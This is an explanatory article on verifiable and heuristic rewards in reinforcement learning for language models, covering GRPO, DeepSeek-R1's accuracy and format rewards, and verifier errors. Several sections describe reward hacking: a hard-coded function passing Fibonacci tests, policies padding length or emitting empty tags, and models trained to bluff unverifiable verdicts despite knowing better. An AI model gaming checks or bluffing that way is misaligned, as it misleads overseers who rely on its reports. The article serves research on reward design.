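# Verifiable and heuristic rewards in reinforcement learning for language models

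## What is a verifiable reward, and what is a heuristic one?

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scoring rule assigns the output a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. The model being trained is called the policy because it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training.

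The algorithm works the same way wherever the reward comes from. For some tasks, a program can check the response against something outside the model, such as an answer key, a set of tests or a proof checker. The resulting score, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, is a verifiable reward, and the program or model that decides is the verifier. Other tasks have no such check, or only an expensive one. For these, developers use a heuristic reward, or proxy reward, which scores something that tends to accompany success, such as another model's opinion of the response, its length, or its agreement with other samples.

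### How a reward changes the model

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarizes the procedure as a cycle of sampling several answers to each question, adjusting the model's parameters towards the correct ones, and then repeating the same questions. The model needs several answers per question because a score means little without others to compare it with. If the model always gets a question right, a reward of 1 on that question doesn't change its parameters.

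*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm that most of the research below uses, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of G rollouts for one prompt and compares each rollout's reward with the group's average:

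$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. The update raises the probability of every token in the rollout if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, with a larger change when the advantage is further from zero. Two further terms, a clip on the size of each change and a penalty for moving far from a reference model, keep the policy from changing too fast.

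Suppose the policy attempts a math problem eight times and gets two attempts right, with a reward of 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, so each attempt with the rarer outcome has an advantage of larger magnitude.

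The standard deviation does more here than tidy up the scale. For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update from one prompt equals

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $k$ is the number of correct rollouts and $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average directions in parameter space that would make the correct and the incorrect rollouts more likely. The multiplier σ peaks when the group splits evenly. It is zero when all the rollouts are right or all are wrong, and such a group produces no update at all. With a success rate of $p$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, or about one time in ten for the policy in the example. Real problem sets contain many questions that are far too easy or too hard: on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems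 with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of silent groups at 44% for groups of eight. This waste is part of the appeal of heuristic rewards. Partial credit or a judge's score can separate eight wrong answers where a strict check gives them all zero.

### Where the term comes from

Before 2024, the best-known use of reinforcement learning on language models was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which response people prefer. They then use the reward model's scores to train the language model. This suits a request to explain opportunity cost, where a good response is clear and helpful. A request to add up the primes below 20 doesn't need a model of human preferences, because a program can check the response against the correct sum, 77.

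*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which presents a family of openly released models and their training recipe, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function that returned 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The paper named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The roughly 30,000 training prompts included 7,473 from GSM8K (grade-school math), 7,500 from MATH (competition problems) and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can test. Training on answers known to be correct was already an old idea, and Lambert recalls that the working name was "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The team dropped that name because many tasks have no single true answer. For example, many different programs compute the Fibonacci numbers, and a test can check any of them. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model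 released in January 2025, then made the approach popular.

In the *Tülu 3* experiments, training on each of the three kinds of prompt raised the matching test score but did not reliably raise the average over all evaluations. Adding the reward model's scores to the verifiable reward gave noisier results. The recipe that gave RLVR its name also included a heuristic term, a 10-point deduction for any response that reached the length limit before finishing, regardless of whether its answer was right.

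### The range of rewards

Surveys usually sort rewards by what produces the score. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) distinguishes learned reward models, rules and language models acting as judges. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) put models that reward themselves in a separate family. They also sort rewards by whether they arrive once at the end of a response, after each reasoning step, or at every token. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), uses a division that is more useful for questions about error. It sorts rewards by whether they have a trusted reference (an answer key or a test) and whether they have a checker to compare the response with it. The table below runs roughly from rewards with both to rewards with neither.

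| Reward | What it checks | What it costs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer match | Whether the final answer in the response equals a reference answer | Very little computation; one reference answer per problem | The reference is right, and the program recognizes equal answers in different notation |
| Unit tests | Whether a program gives the expected output on chosen inputs | Running the code safely; writing the tests | The tests cover the behavior that matters, and the policy cannot alter them |
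| Formal proof | Whether a proof in a formal language follows from the rules of logic | Often more time than the training step itself; a formal version of each problem | The formal statement means the same as the original problem |
| Model-based answer matching | Whether a language model finds the answer equivalent to a reference | At least one model call per response; reference answers | The model recognizes equivalence and ignores persuasive wording |
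| Rubric | Whether a judge model finds that the response meets written criteria | Judge calls for every response; writing the criteria | The criteria capture quality, and the judge applies them correctly |
| Preference model | How highly a network trained on comparisons rates the response | Collecting the comparisons; running a second network | The scores stay meaningful on responses unlike the training data |
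| Process reward model | How sound each reasoning step looks to a learned model | Labels for individual steps; running a second network | Steps that look sound make up a sound solution |
| Length or format term | The number of tokens, or the presence of tags and headings | Almost nothing | Form goes together with quality |
| Majority vote | Whether the answer matches the policy's most frequent answer | Several samples, which GRPO draws anyway | The most frequent answer is the right one |
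| Self-confidence | How much probability the policy places on its own output | At most another pass through the policy | Confidence tracks correctness |

The time and money needed to compute a reward do not follow the order of the rows. *JURY-RL* (2026), which checks the policy's majority answer with the proof assistant Lean, measured about 200 seconds of proof checking on top of 100 seconds of training for a step of 128 questions. A judge model with 72 billion parameters took about 80 seconds for the same job. In the setup of *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), a learned reward model lengthened each step by only 8.28% compared with a random reward, and a simple word-overlap score by 0.67%. Judges become expensive when they have to look things up. *Features as Rewards* (2026) estimates $344,064 in search fees alone for 300 training steps with a web-searching judge, against $3,818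 for a reward read from a model's internal activations. Rewards within one row also vary widely. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded by rubric, the reference verifiers in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) needed 2.7 times as many judge calls per task as the verifiers selected for training.

A reward is verifiable if it checks the task itself and heuristic if it checks a stand-in, however exact the check is. For example, a program can count words without error, but the count is a verifiable reward only if the user asked for a certain length, such as fewer than 100 words. If the count is used as a proxy for thoroughness, it is a heuristic. Many training recipes contain both kinds. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual rule-based reward as a correctness term plus a format term, which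 gets the policy to put its answer where the program can find it. Model-based matching and rubrics are harder to classify, since they may use a real reference or a sensible list of criteria, but a fallible model gives the verdict.

### What a passed check establishes

"Verifiable" describes how the score is produced, and the score can still be wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) accordingly lists programmatic verifiers among the proxy rewards, alongside human and AI labels. The intended or true reward $r^*$ is the one the designer has in mind, and the emitted reward $\tilde{r}$ is the one the verifier returns. A false positive is a wrong response that earns the reward ($r^* = 0$, $\tilde{r} = 1$), and a false negative is a right response that does not ($r^* = 1$, $\tilde{r} = 0$).

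A checker can easily reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. A program that compares strings rejects "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Lambert's textbook example tests a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number by checking that the inputs 0, 1 and 10 give 0, 1 and 55. A function that returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for everything else passes all three tests. Lean is far stricter, but as Gupta and Joshi point out, it certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

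Sometimes the designer has to decide what counts as a verifier error. The primes below 20 add up to 77. A response that wrongly counts 1 as a prime and then makes an addition mistake that lowers the total by 1 also gets 77. Accepting this response is a false positive if the reward is intended for valid reasoning, but not if it is intended only for a correct final answer.

In the earlier example, two of eight rollouts are correct. If the verifier also accepts one wrong rollout, the mean reward is 0.375, the standard deviation is 0.484, and each accepted rollout has an advantage of +1.29. The update then reinforces the wrong rollout as strongly as the two correct ones, whose advantage would have been +1.73 without the error. If the verifier instead rejects one of the two correct rollouts, that rollout has an advantage of −0.38, and the update makes a correct answer less likely.

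*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves, under idealized conditions, that GRPO raises the policy's probability of success above that of the reference model. Success here means a reward of 1, and the proof holds for any binary reward, so, as Gupta and Joshi note, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. They cite an earlier survey, by Srivastava and Aggarwal, that presents RLVR as all but eliminating the problem because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. That may well be true of the compiler, but the Fibonacci function above earns full reward without tricking it.

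### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the term for cases where optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Their formal definition concerns a pair of rewards. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected total of each reward under a policy π. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

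$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A pair of rewards is hackable if some change of policy increases one and decreases the other. The paper's example is a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two choices of rooms in the opposite order from the owner.

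That second proxy is safe only if the robot never acts at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing scores 0.5 on both rewards. One that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 with the owner, so the two rewards again rank the robots in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Language models are stochastic policies, so by this standard practically any imperfect reward is hackable.

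*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability cannot predict much about a particular training run, because nearly every proxy reward is hackable. Hackability shows that some change in policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, but not whether the trained policy ends up doing well or badly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical threshold, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. The usual sign in a training log is that the training reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Detecting this requires a second, trusted measurement that training does not use.

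### Bias and instability

An imperfect reward can be biased or make training unstable, and these two problems have different remedies. A reward is biased when the update, averaged over all the rollouts the policy might have produced, points away from the true objective. Training is unstable when it diverges, oscillates or collapses.

The Fibonacci tests give a small example of bias. Suppose that one rollout in eight, on average, is the function that returns 55 for everything else. Whenever it appears among correct and failing programs, it gets a positive advantage. Larger groups do not remove the bias; they only estimate the same wrong direction more precisely. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that, for a basic policy-gradient method, averaging over more samples reduces the variance but not the bias. Longer training does not help either. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World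 Models* (2026) analyzes agents whose rewards come from a learned simulator and derives an error bound with separate terms for bias and noise. The bias term contains neither the number of training steps nor the step size.

If a verifier's errors are random and their probability depends only on whether the response is correct, they shrink the expected signal by a factor known as Youden's J. They don't change the signal's direction as long as this factor is positive.

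Training can become unstable even when every reward is correct. Late in training, a batch of 100 prompts might include 95 for which every attempt gets the same reward. Only the other five then push the policy towards better answers, while the terms that keep it random or close to its starting point still act on all 100. *RAGEN-2* (2026) reports this pattern in agents that act over several turns. As rewards within each prompt become uniform, updates carry less information about the task, and the policy can start giving template answers that hardly depend on the question. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) collects further causes from work on search agents. In one, successful and failed attempts share so many actions that punishing the failures also makes the correct actions less likely.

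Training can also run smoothly towards the wrong goal, which is harder to notice. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) studies this with simulated walking robots. The robots train first on a clean reward and then on one with a fixed shift added at each step, but they are always evaluated on the clean reward. The paper tracks the size of the updates separately from the true return, because a smooth training curve is not evidence that the policy is still improving at the task.

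The true reward can collapse because the policy has found a false positive in the verifier or because the optimization itself has failed. The training reward helps to tell these causes apart. It stays high or climbs if the policy has found a false positive, but falls along with the true reward if the verifier is accurate and the optimization has failed.

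## Why do developers start with accuracy and format rewards, and what do these miss?

Developers can avoid some of these problems by rewarding only what a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025 by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes two models built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter network that had only learned to predict text. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with two simple reward terms of this kind. It then trained DeepSeek-R1 in several more stages to fix what those terms had missed.

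### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero's reward was the sum of an accuracy term and a format term with equal weight:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

On math problems, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the reference answer. On competition programming problems, a program ran the model's code on a set of tests. The format reward was for enclosing the reasoning in a pair of tags. Neither the accuracy reward nor the format reward depended on what the reasoning contained. DeepSeek also skipped the usual stage of first training the model to imitate worked solutions, because it hypothesized that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would explore.

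Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, although the reward measured neither length nor self-checking. The reward was not the only cause of the gains, since accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens.

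DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, either to score final answers or individual steps. In its experience, policies learned to exploit such models during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the pipeline.

### The later stages of DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero was good at math, but its responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It also did poorly on requests that have no answer key. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares responses to general requests, its win rate was 24.7%, compared with 87.6% for the finished R1.

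For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, it added a third term to the reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the reasoning in the target language}}{\text{all words of the reasoning}}$$

DeepSeek measured the effect of this term by training a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the term, the reasoning mixed languages more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, math scores hardly changed, and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people find the output easier to read. The share of words in one language would be a poor heuristic for accuracy, but DeepSeek wanted readable reasoning for its own sake.

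After another round of fine-tuning, a second reinforcement learning stage ran for 1,700 steps. Reasoning prompts kept their rule-based rewards, and DeepSeek added general requests and preference-model scores only for the last 400 steps. To build training data for the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of responses four times, with the two responses in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset so that the reward model would not learn to score answers higher for being long. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that longer training on this signal can still lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, got worse.

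That run gives limited support for R1-Zero's design, because the helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses to non-reasoning questions and so had little basis for scoring code. A model trained to compare a math answer with a reference could be more reliable.

Each reward mainly improved the kind of task it scored. The first reinforcement learning stage, which used rule-based rewards, raised accuracy on AIME from 59.0% to 74.0%. The score on ArenaHard, another test in which a judge model scores responses to general requests, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The second stage added preference scores, and ArenaHard rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

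A month before R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a learned reward model alongside rules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rules that checked math answers in a set format and tested code with test cases, and a reward model that scored all other responses. When a question had a free-form reference answer, the reward model decided whether the response matched it. For requests without a reference, such as creative writing, it scored the response given only the question. DeepSeek trained this model on data that included the reasoning behind each score to make it harder to exploit. V3's reward thus let a neural network decide whether some factual answers were correct. R1-Zero's reward ruled this out, which left fewer questions to train on because a program had to be able to recognize the answer.

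For open-ended questions, DeepSeek also had V3 vote on responses, guided by written principles, and used the votes as feedback. Combining six votes raised V3's score on RewardBench, a test of how well models judge responses, from 87.0 to 89.6.

### What a format reward does

A response that adds up the primes below 20 contains many numbers, so the program that checks the answer will sometimes pick the wrong one if the final answer has no fixed place. Tags around the reasoning also allowed DeepSeek to apply its helpfulness model to the final summary alone.

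The format term matters most at the beginning of training. Suppose that all eight rollouts for a hard problem are wrong, but six of them use the tags. With equal weights, those six score 1 and the other two score 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each tagged rollout has an advantage of +0.58 and each untagged one has −1.73. The update therefore makes six wrong answers more likely because they use the tags. Once all eight rollouts use the tags, the format term adds 1 to every reward and has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the mean.

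Some developers omit the format reward. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the many attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, reports that Hu and colleagues trained a model called Open-Reasoner-Zero with only an accuracy reward and described the format in the prompt. The model still learned the format quickly. This makes sense if the grading program looks for the answer only in the required place, because a correct answer anywhere else then gets no reward. The 32-billion-parameter version of Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, against 47.0% for a model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base in the same way as R1-Zero. The two projects differ in more than their rewards, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the format reward, but a model can evidently reach this level without one.

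A format reward can also encourage reward hacking, a finding that Zhang and colleagues attribute to both Hu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues. A program that looks for tags does not check whether the text between them is reasoning. If accuracy and format have equal weights, an empty pair of tags followed by a wrong answer earns half of the maximum reward. Multiplying the two terms instead of adding them would remove this reward, but then the eight wrong answers in the example would produce no update, and the policy would have to find the format and the right answer together.

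### Four reasons for starting simple, and how well they hold

Simple rewards usually take little compute. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training agents for long tasks, describes rewards generated by models as a main bottleneck as training scales up. But a rule is quick to run only if the program can easily access what it checks. *GSAR* (2026) trains agents that operate Android phones, where a rule-based check has to query the device repeatedly. Using a model to judge the agent's progress after each action took less time overall, but the rules produced a better agent. They raised the success rate from 26.7% to 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for the model's judgments. DeepSeek had a similar problem with software engineering tasks. Evaluation took so long that it did little reinforcement learning on them, and R1 improved little on V3 there.

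The usual argument for rules is that a policy cannot easily game them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls rule-based validation "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", and Pan and colleagues describe it more cautiously as less susceptible to reward hacking. But a rule that is hard to game can still be inaccurate, and string-matching programs reject some correct answers. For questions in science, engineering and math, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open-weight model, compared math-verify, a standard rule-based program, with verifiers that are language models. After 450 training steps, results with the model-based verifiers were better by 2.0% on average. So over a short run, a rule's mistakes can do more harm than a model's. R1-Zero's training was more than twenty times as long, which gives a policy much more time to find a weakness in a neural verifier.

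Failures are also easier to diagnose with a simple reward. If a response scores 1 for format and 0 for accuracy, a developer can look at the boxed answer and see what went wrong. A judge's score of 0.6 is harder to interpret. Even so, a 0 may mean that the problem is too hard, the reference answer is wrong, or the checking program crashed. Zhang and colleagues report that the developers of DeepScaleR, a small math model, found that problems their model never solved were often impossible to verify or contained errors. When a rule-based check fails to run, *AgentOmnia* sends the response to a language model for a second evaluation. This keeps a technical fault from being mistaken for a wrong answer, but it also makes a rule-based reward depend partly on a fallible judge.

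Finally, a simple reward gives developers a baseline for judging anything they add later. DeepSeek tested the language-consistency term this way. The two runs differed only in that term, and the drop in coding performance was visible. Comparisons are less useful when other settings change too. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trains a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a detailed rubric and with a binary reward. With the rubric, the training program replaces any group of rollouts that all have the same reward. With the binary reward, it keeps those groups, because the experiment is meant to show how training stalls on them. This is a reasonable way to demonstrate the stall, but it favors the rubric as a guide to which reward to choose, because a developer using a binary reward would probably replace those groups too.

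### A small comparison on GSM8K

*Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, a bachelor's thesis by Pradipta at the University of Groningen, directly compares simple and complex rewards. Pradipta trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, with five training runs for each of three rewards. All three rewards gave zero to any response without the required tags.

| Terms and weights | Accuracy on test problems | Mean response length |
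|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.8, format 0.2 | 48.4% | 287 tokens |
| Accuracy 0.8, format 0.05, length 0.1, repetition 0.05 | 22.8% | 412 tokens |
| Accuracy 0.7, format 0.05, length 0.1, repetition 0.05, reasoning markers 0.1 | 29.9% | 385 tokens |

Three of the five runs with the length and repetition terms collapsed, and on average, training with this reward barely improved the model. Pradipta found that the policy had learned to earn the length bonus by writing long responses with little content. It could do this because the length term increases with response length, up to a cap, whether the answer is right or wrong. For a wrong answer, the term rises from −0.9 for an empty response to −0.1 at 500 tokens. For a right answer, it rises from 0.8 to 1.8. The idea for the term came from work by Yeo and colleagues, but according to Zhang and colleagues, that work favored longer reasoning only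 for wrong answers and shorter responses for right ones. The results may therefore show more about this particular length term than about adding terms in general.

The reasoning-marker term rewarded the model for phrases such as "Step 1" and "Next". With only accuracy and format rewards, 64.9% of responses already contained such markers. Adding the term raised this to nearly all responses, but the model solved fewer problems. The thesis also reports that responses with step markers were right 48% to 52% of the time under every reward, which is hard to reconcile with the model's overall accuracy of 29.9% with the added term. If nearly every response had the markers, overall accuracy should have been close to 50%.

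The evidence is too thin to support Pradipta's conclusion that simple rewards work better regardless of scale. Pradipta tested one small model on one dataset of grade-school problems, with groups of only six rollouts. The learning rate was about 17 times the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, which may have added to the instability. The thesis still shows why a baseline is worth having, since the result of 29.9% would have looked like a modest success without the 48.4% for comparison.

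### Groups that teach nothing

A strict accuracy reward needs a policy that already succeeds now and then. Take a problem that the policy solves 2% of the time. The probability that all eight rollouts in a group fail is

$$0.98^8 = 0.85$$

so 85% of such groups produce no update. With 16 rollouts, as in R1-Zero's training, the share is still 72%. It takes 114 rollouts to bring it below 10%. DeepSeek's base model had seen a great deal of math and code in pretraining, and *DeepSeek-R1* credits this with enabling it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to pick out. A weaker base model might have learned far less from the same reward.

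The opposite case is a group in which every rollout succeeds. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) had to avoid this in a simple game where an agent tries to escape a room. The game normally allows 20 steps, which is enough for every attempt to succeed. For reinforcement learning, the experiment cut the limit to between four and seven steps so that some attempts would fail.

With larger models, developers usually change how they select problems instead. Among the projects that Zhang and colleagues survey, Light-R1 and Skywork-OR1 kept problems that a trained model solved some of the time. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses only groups of answers that include at least one right and one wrong. Skywork-OR1 also dropped problems once the policy solved them in every attempt. The developers of Xiaomi's MiMo model argued that dropping solved problems makes the updates unstable, so they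 moved these problems to a separate pool and drew from it 10% of the time.

Filtering saves computation, but it cannot produce a training signal from problems the policy never solves. These problems drop out of training, though they are the ones for which developers most want partial credit.

### Guessing and bluffing

An accuracy reward also gives a model no reason to admit that it does not know something. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs a penalty λ. A model that would be right with probability $p$ can expect

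$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\,\lambda$$

from giving an answer. Under a reward of 1 or 0, λ is zero, and the expected reward for answering is just $p$. That is never less than the 0 for abstaining, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right pays better than an honest "I don't know". Abstaining becomes the better choice only if λ is greater than $p/(1-p)$.

Too high a penalty creates the opposite problem. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with this kind of reward on grade-school math. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the threshold was 0.701/0.299 ≈ 2.3. It kept answering with a penalty of about 3, but when the penalty was about 9, it ended up claiming ignorance on almost every problem, including many it could have solved.

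Bottman and Oblomkov are mainly interested in a harder case, in which the verifier can confirm one answer but not the other. A model has to say whether a program is correct. If it says that the program has a bug, it can give an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm this. No set of tests can confirm that a program is correct. A reward that relies on tests therefore pays for "correct" whenever the tests miss the bug. On such a program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns its reward $b$. An attempt to find the bug earns $r$, but only with probability $p$. If $k$ of the $n$ rollouts in a group bluff and the rest attempt to find the bug, the expected advantages are

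$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b)$$

Suppose a bluff and a correct answer both receive a reward of 1, and the model finds the bug 73.5% of the time, as one of the coding models in the study did before training. In a group of four bluffs and four attempts, each bluff has an expected advantage of +0.13 and each attempt −0.13. The update favors the bluff even though the model can usually find the bug. These formulas omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as the experiments did. Including it would change the threshold.

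The simple prediction is that the model will keep giving honest verdicts if $pr/b$ is greater than 1. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions, using math problems, buggy Python functions and logic puzzles in which the model must decide whether a statement follows from given rules. They deliberately rewarded one of the two verdicts without checking it. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant items.

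When the ratio was just below 1, the outcome depended on how fast the model improved. In four runs on the logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, honesty first fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, because the model got better at proving its honest answers and so received more reward for them. The control runs rewarded the honest verdict at random, with the same average reward at the start. Honesty collapsed in all of them, because getting better at the task did not increase the reward.

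Rewarding bug reports more heavily does not fully solve the problem. At a ratio of 3, two coding models found bugs well but called many correct programs buggy. The share of correct programs they recognized fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. On the harder logic puzzles, changing the reward partway through training worked better. A model trained first with a reward only for answers with a valid proof, and then at a ratio of 0.92, ended up honest on 78% to 82% of the relevant items, compared with 20% to 47% for a model trained at that ratio from the start.

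The collapsed models could still tell the cases apart. A simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations before training still ranked true statements above false ones in 92% to 99% of pairs. So the term "bluffing" seems fair, at least for the logic puzzles. All of these models are small, though, and most of the coding results come from single runs. A real training setup would also run any available tests, which would catch many of the bluffs that this reward missed.

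### Right answers from flawed reasoning

An accuracy reward reinforces a mistaken argument when the argument happens to reach the right answer. How often this happens depends on how easy the answer is to reach by luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, eight blind guesses produce a mix of right and wrong answers 90% of the time, and the update then reinforces whatever text came before the lucky guesses. This is one reason to leave such questions out, and according to Zhang and colleagues, the Big-Math collection excludes them as unsuitable for verification.

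On problems where luck rarely helps, sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so it earns more reward on average. R1-Zero's improvement on AIME is consistent with this. But AIME scores, like the training reward, depend only on final answers, so they don't measure how many of the solutions were sound.

Developers of judge models face a version of the same problem. Many of these models write a critique $c$ of two responses before they give a verdict $l$. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) writes the probability of the whole output, given the request and responses $x$, as

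$$P(c, l \mid x) = P(c \mid x)\,P(l \mid x, c)$$

and points out that training supervises only the second factor. The paper considers it a misconception that correct verdicts will teach a model to analyze well. A reasoning model has the same structure, with its reasoning in place of the critique, although the paper itself is about judges. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes a remedy for judges. A second model looks for cases in which the judge preferred the right response for a bad reason, and reduces the judge's training reward when it finds one. Using the same method on the policy would mean bringing back a neural model to score reasoning, which DeepSeek had tried to avoid.

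### Tasks without an answer key, and practice in 2026

Accuracy rewards don't help with essays, advice or research reports. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had no reliable reward for tasks such as writing. For these, it relied on supervised data from human annotators and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. To train longer on such tasks, developers need a reward that stays reliable over more steps.

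Technical reports on open-weight models from 2026 describe mixed systems, in which the type of reward depends on the type of task. *Step 3.5 Flash* uses rule-based checks for logic, instruction following and code. For science, engineering and math, it uses model-based verifiers, which outperformed a rule-based program. When a request has no checkable answer, a judge model compares the response with a fixed reference response. Separate judges score search tasks and written reports, and the report judge marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

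*GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar mix for training general abilities, where the goals include correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on specific tasks. The mix combines rules with two kinds of learned model, one that scores outcomes and one that writes evaluations. The rules are precise and easy to interpret but cover only what a deterministic rule can express. The models that write evaluations cover more and are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. The report presents the combination as a way to offset the weaknesses of each.

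| Report | Checked by rule | Scored by a model |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Math answers in a set format; code with tests | Free-form answers with a reference; creative writing and other open requests |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Math, code and logic; format; language consistency | Helpfulness and safety, in the last 400 steps of the second stage |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Logic, instruction following and code | Science, engineering and math answers; search; reports; open requests |
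| *GLM-5*, general stage | Whatever a deterministic rule can express | Other aspects of correctness and quality |

The biggest change since R1-Zero is in math and science, where *Step 3.5 Flash* uses a neural model to judge whether an answer is right. Code rewards still come from rule-based checks. Some developers keep the simple form of the early rewards even when a model gives the score. For example, *AgentOmnia* sends each rollout to a rule-based check, a rubric or both, and converts every result to 0 or 1 before training.

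## How often are verifiers wrong, and what do random errors do to training?

Audits show that verifiers often make mistakes. Answer matchers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, and tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs. In theory and in most experiments, training can tolerate a lot of random error, but it tolerates a wrong answer key less well.

### Answer matchers

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four programs that convert a math answer to standard notation before comparing it with the reference. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their value, for example by adding a period at the end or writing a fraction as a decimal. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore a mistake, so nobody has to judge the results by hand.

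| Program | Rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Comparison as strings, then as numbers, then by algebra | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| math-verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

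Most of these failures have little to do with mathematics. With its default setting, math-verify can accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a period. Its two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so two research groups that both report using math-verify may be training on quite different rewards. The program in the second row failed only when it could not read an answer, and a developer can detect those answers and send them to another checker.

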